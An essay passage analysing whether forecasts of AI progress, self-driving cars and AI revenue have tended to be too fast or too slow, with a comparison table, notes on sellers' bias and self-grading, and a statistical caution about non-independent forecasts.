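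The failed car forecasts and the recent benchmark forecasts differ both in when people made them and in what they were about. We therefore can't tell from them whether forecasters used to expect progress too soon and now expect it too late, or whether they tend to expect deployment too soon and success on measured tasks too late. Separating the two explanations requires older forecasts about tasks and recent forecasts about deployment.

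| | Measured tasks | Deployment and economic effects |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | Computer chess champion: 30 years too fast. AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy: about three years too slow. Simple Python programming: about two years too slow. | Self-driving cars: executives too fast, Brooks eight years too slow on San Francisco. Rise in AI propaganda: too fast. |
| Since 2024 | FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro: too slow. Millennium problem in 2025: too fast. | AI revenue and work tasks: too slow. Tesla's robotaxis: too fast. Waymo's new cities: too slow. |

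Herbert Simon made the chess forecast. The forecasts about Diplomacy and propaganda come from a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that essay remarkably accurate overall, though Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. The Python example is from a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*. The commenter thought that AI could probably already do in 2023 what experts that year expected it to do in 2025.

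The simple pattern doesn't hold, because every cell of the table includes some forecasts that were too fast and some that were too slow. Recent forecasts also often predicted slower deployment than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports at least one benchmark on which forecasters expected more progress than occurred. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

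Two other differences fit the table better. The first is that many of the forecasts that were too fast came from people with something to sell. Tesla's chief executive said in October 2025 that its Austin fleet would reach 500 cars that year, but a month later he spoke of doubling it to about 60. Waymo also has something to sell, though, and by March 2026 it had reached the ten cities it had promised for that year. The second difference is that a company can sell software through computers its customers already own, whereas driverless taxis need vehicles, permits and preparation in each city. That would explain why AI revenue beat forecasts while driverless cars fell behind theirs, although a handful of examples can't prove it.

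The six comparisons in Todd's review are also not independent. If they were, and each forecast had an even chance of being too slow, all six would be too slow about once in 64 times. But all six depend on how fast AI improved over much the same period. If that shared trend pushed them all in the same direction, the chance of all six being too slow could be close to one in two.

Todd, Brooks and the AI Futures Project also chose which forecasts to discuss and graded their own. All three report mistakes they could have left out, which is reassuring, but they still decided what counted as close enough. Self-grading can be generous, as the futures blog Andy Hinesight shows. Its author rated his and his colleagues' forecasts about 67% accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to be exactly right 78% of the time, while Albright's panel, judging other people's forecasts, passed fewer than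 half.

The recent run of underestimates is a good reason to stop assuming that AI progress will return to its slower pre-2024 pace. It is a weaker reason to move every new forecast date earlier, because a forecaster who has already switched to the faster trend would be correcting the same mistake twice. Fye and colleagues found no general tendency to predict that technology will arrive later than it does, so wider ranges are easier to justify than earlier dates.
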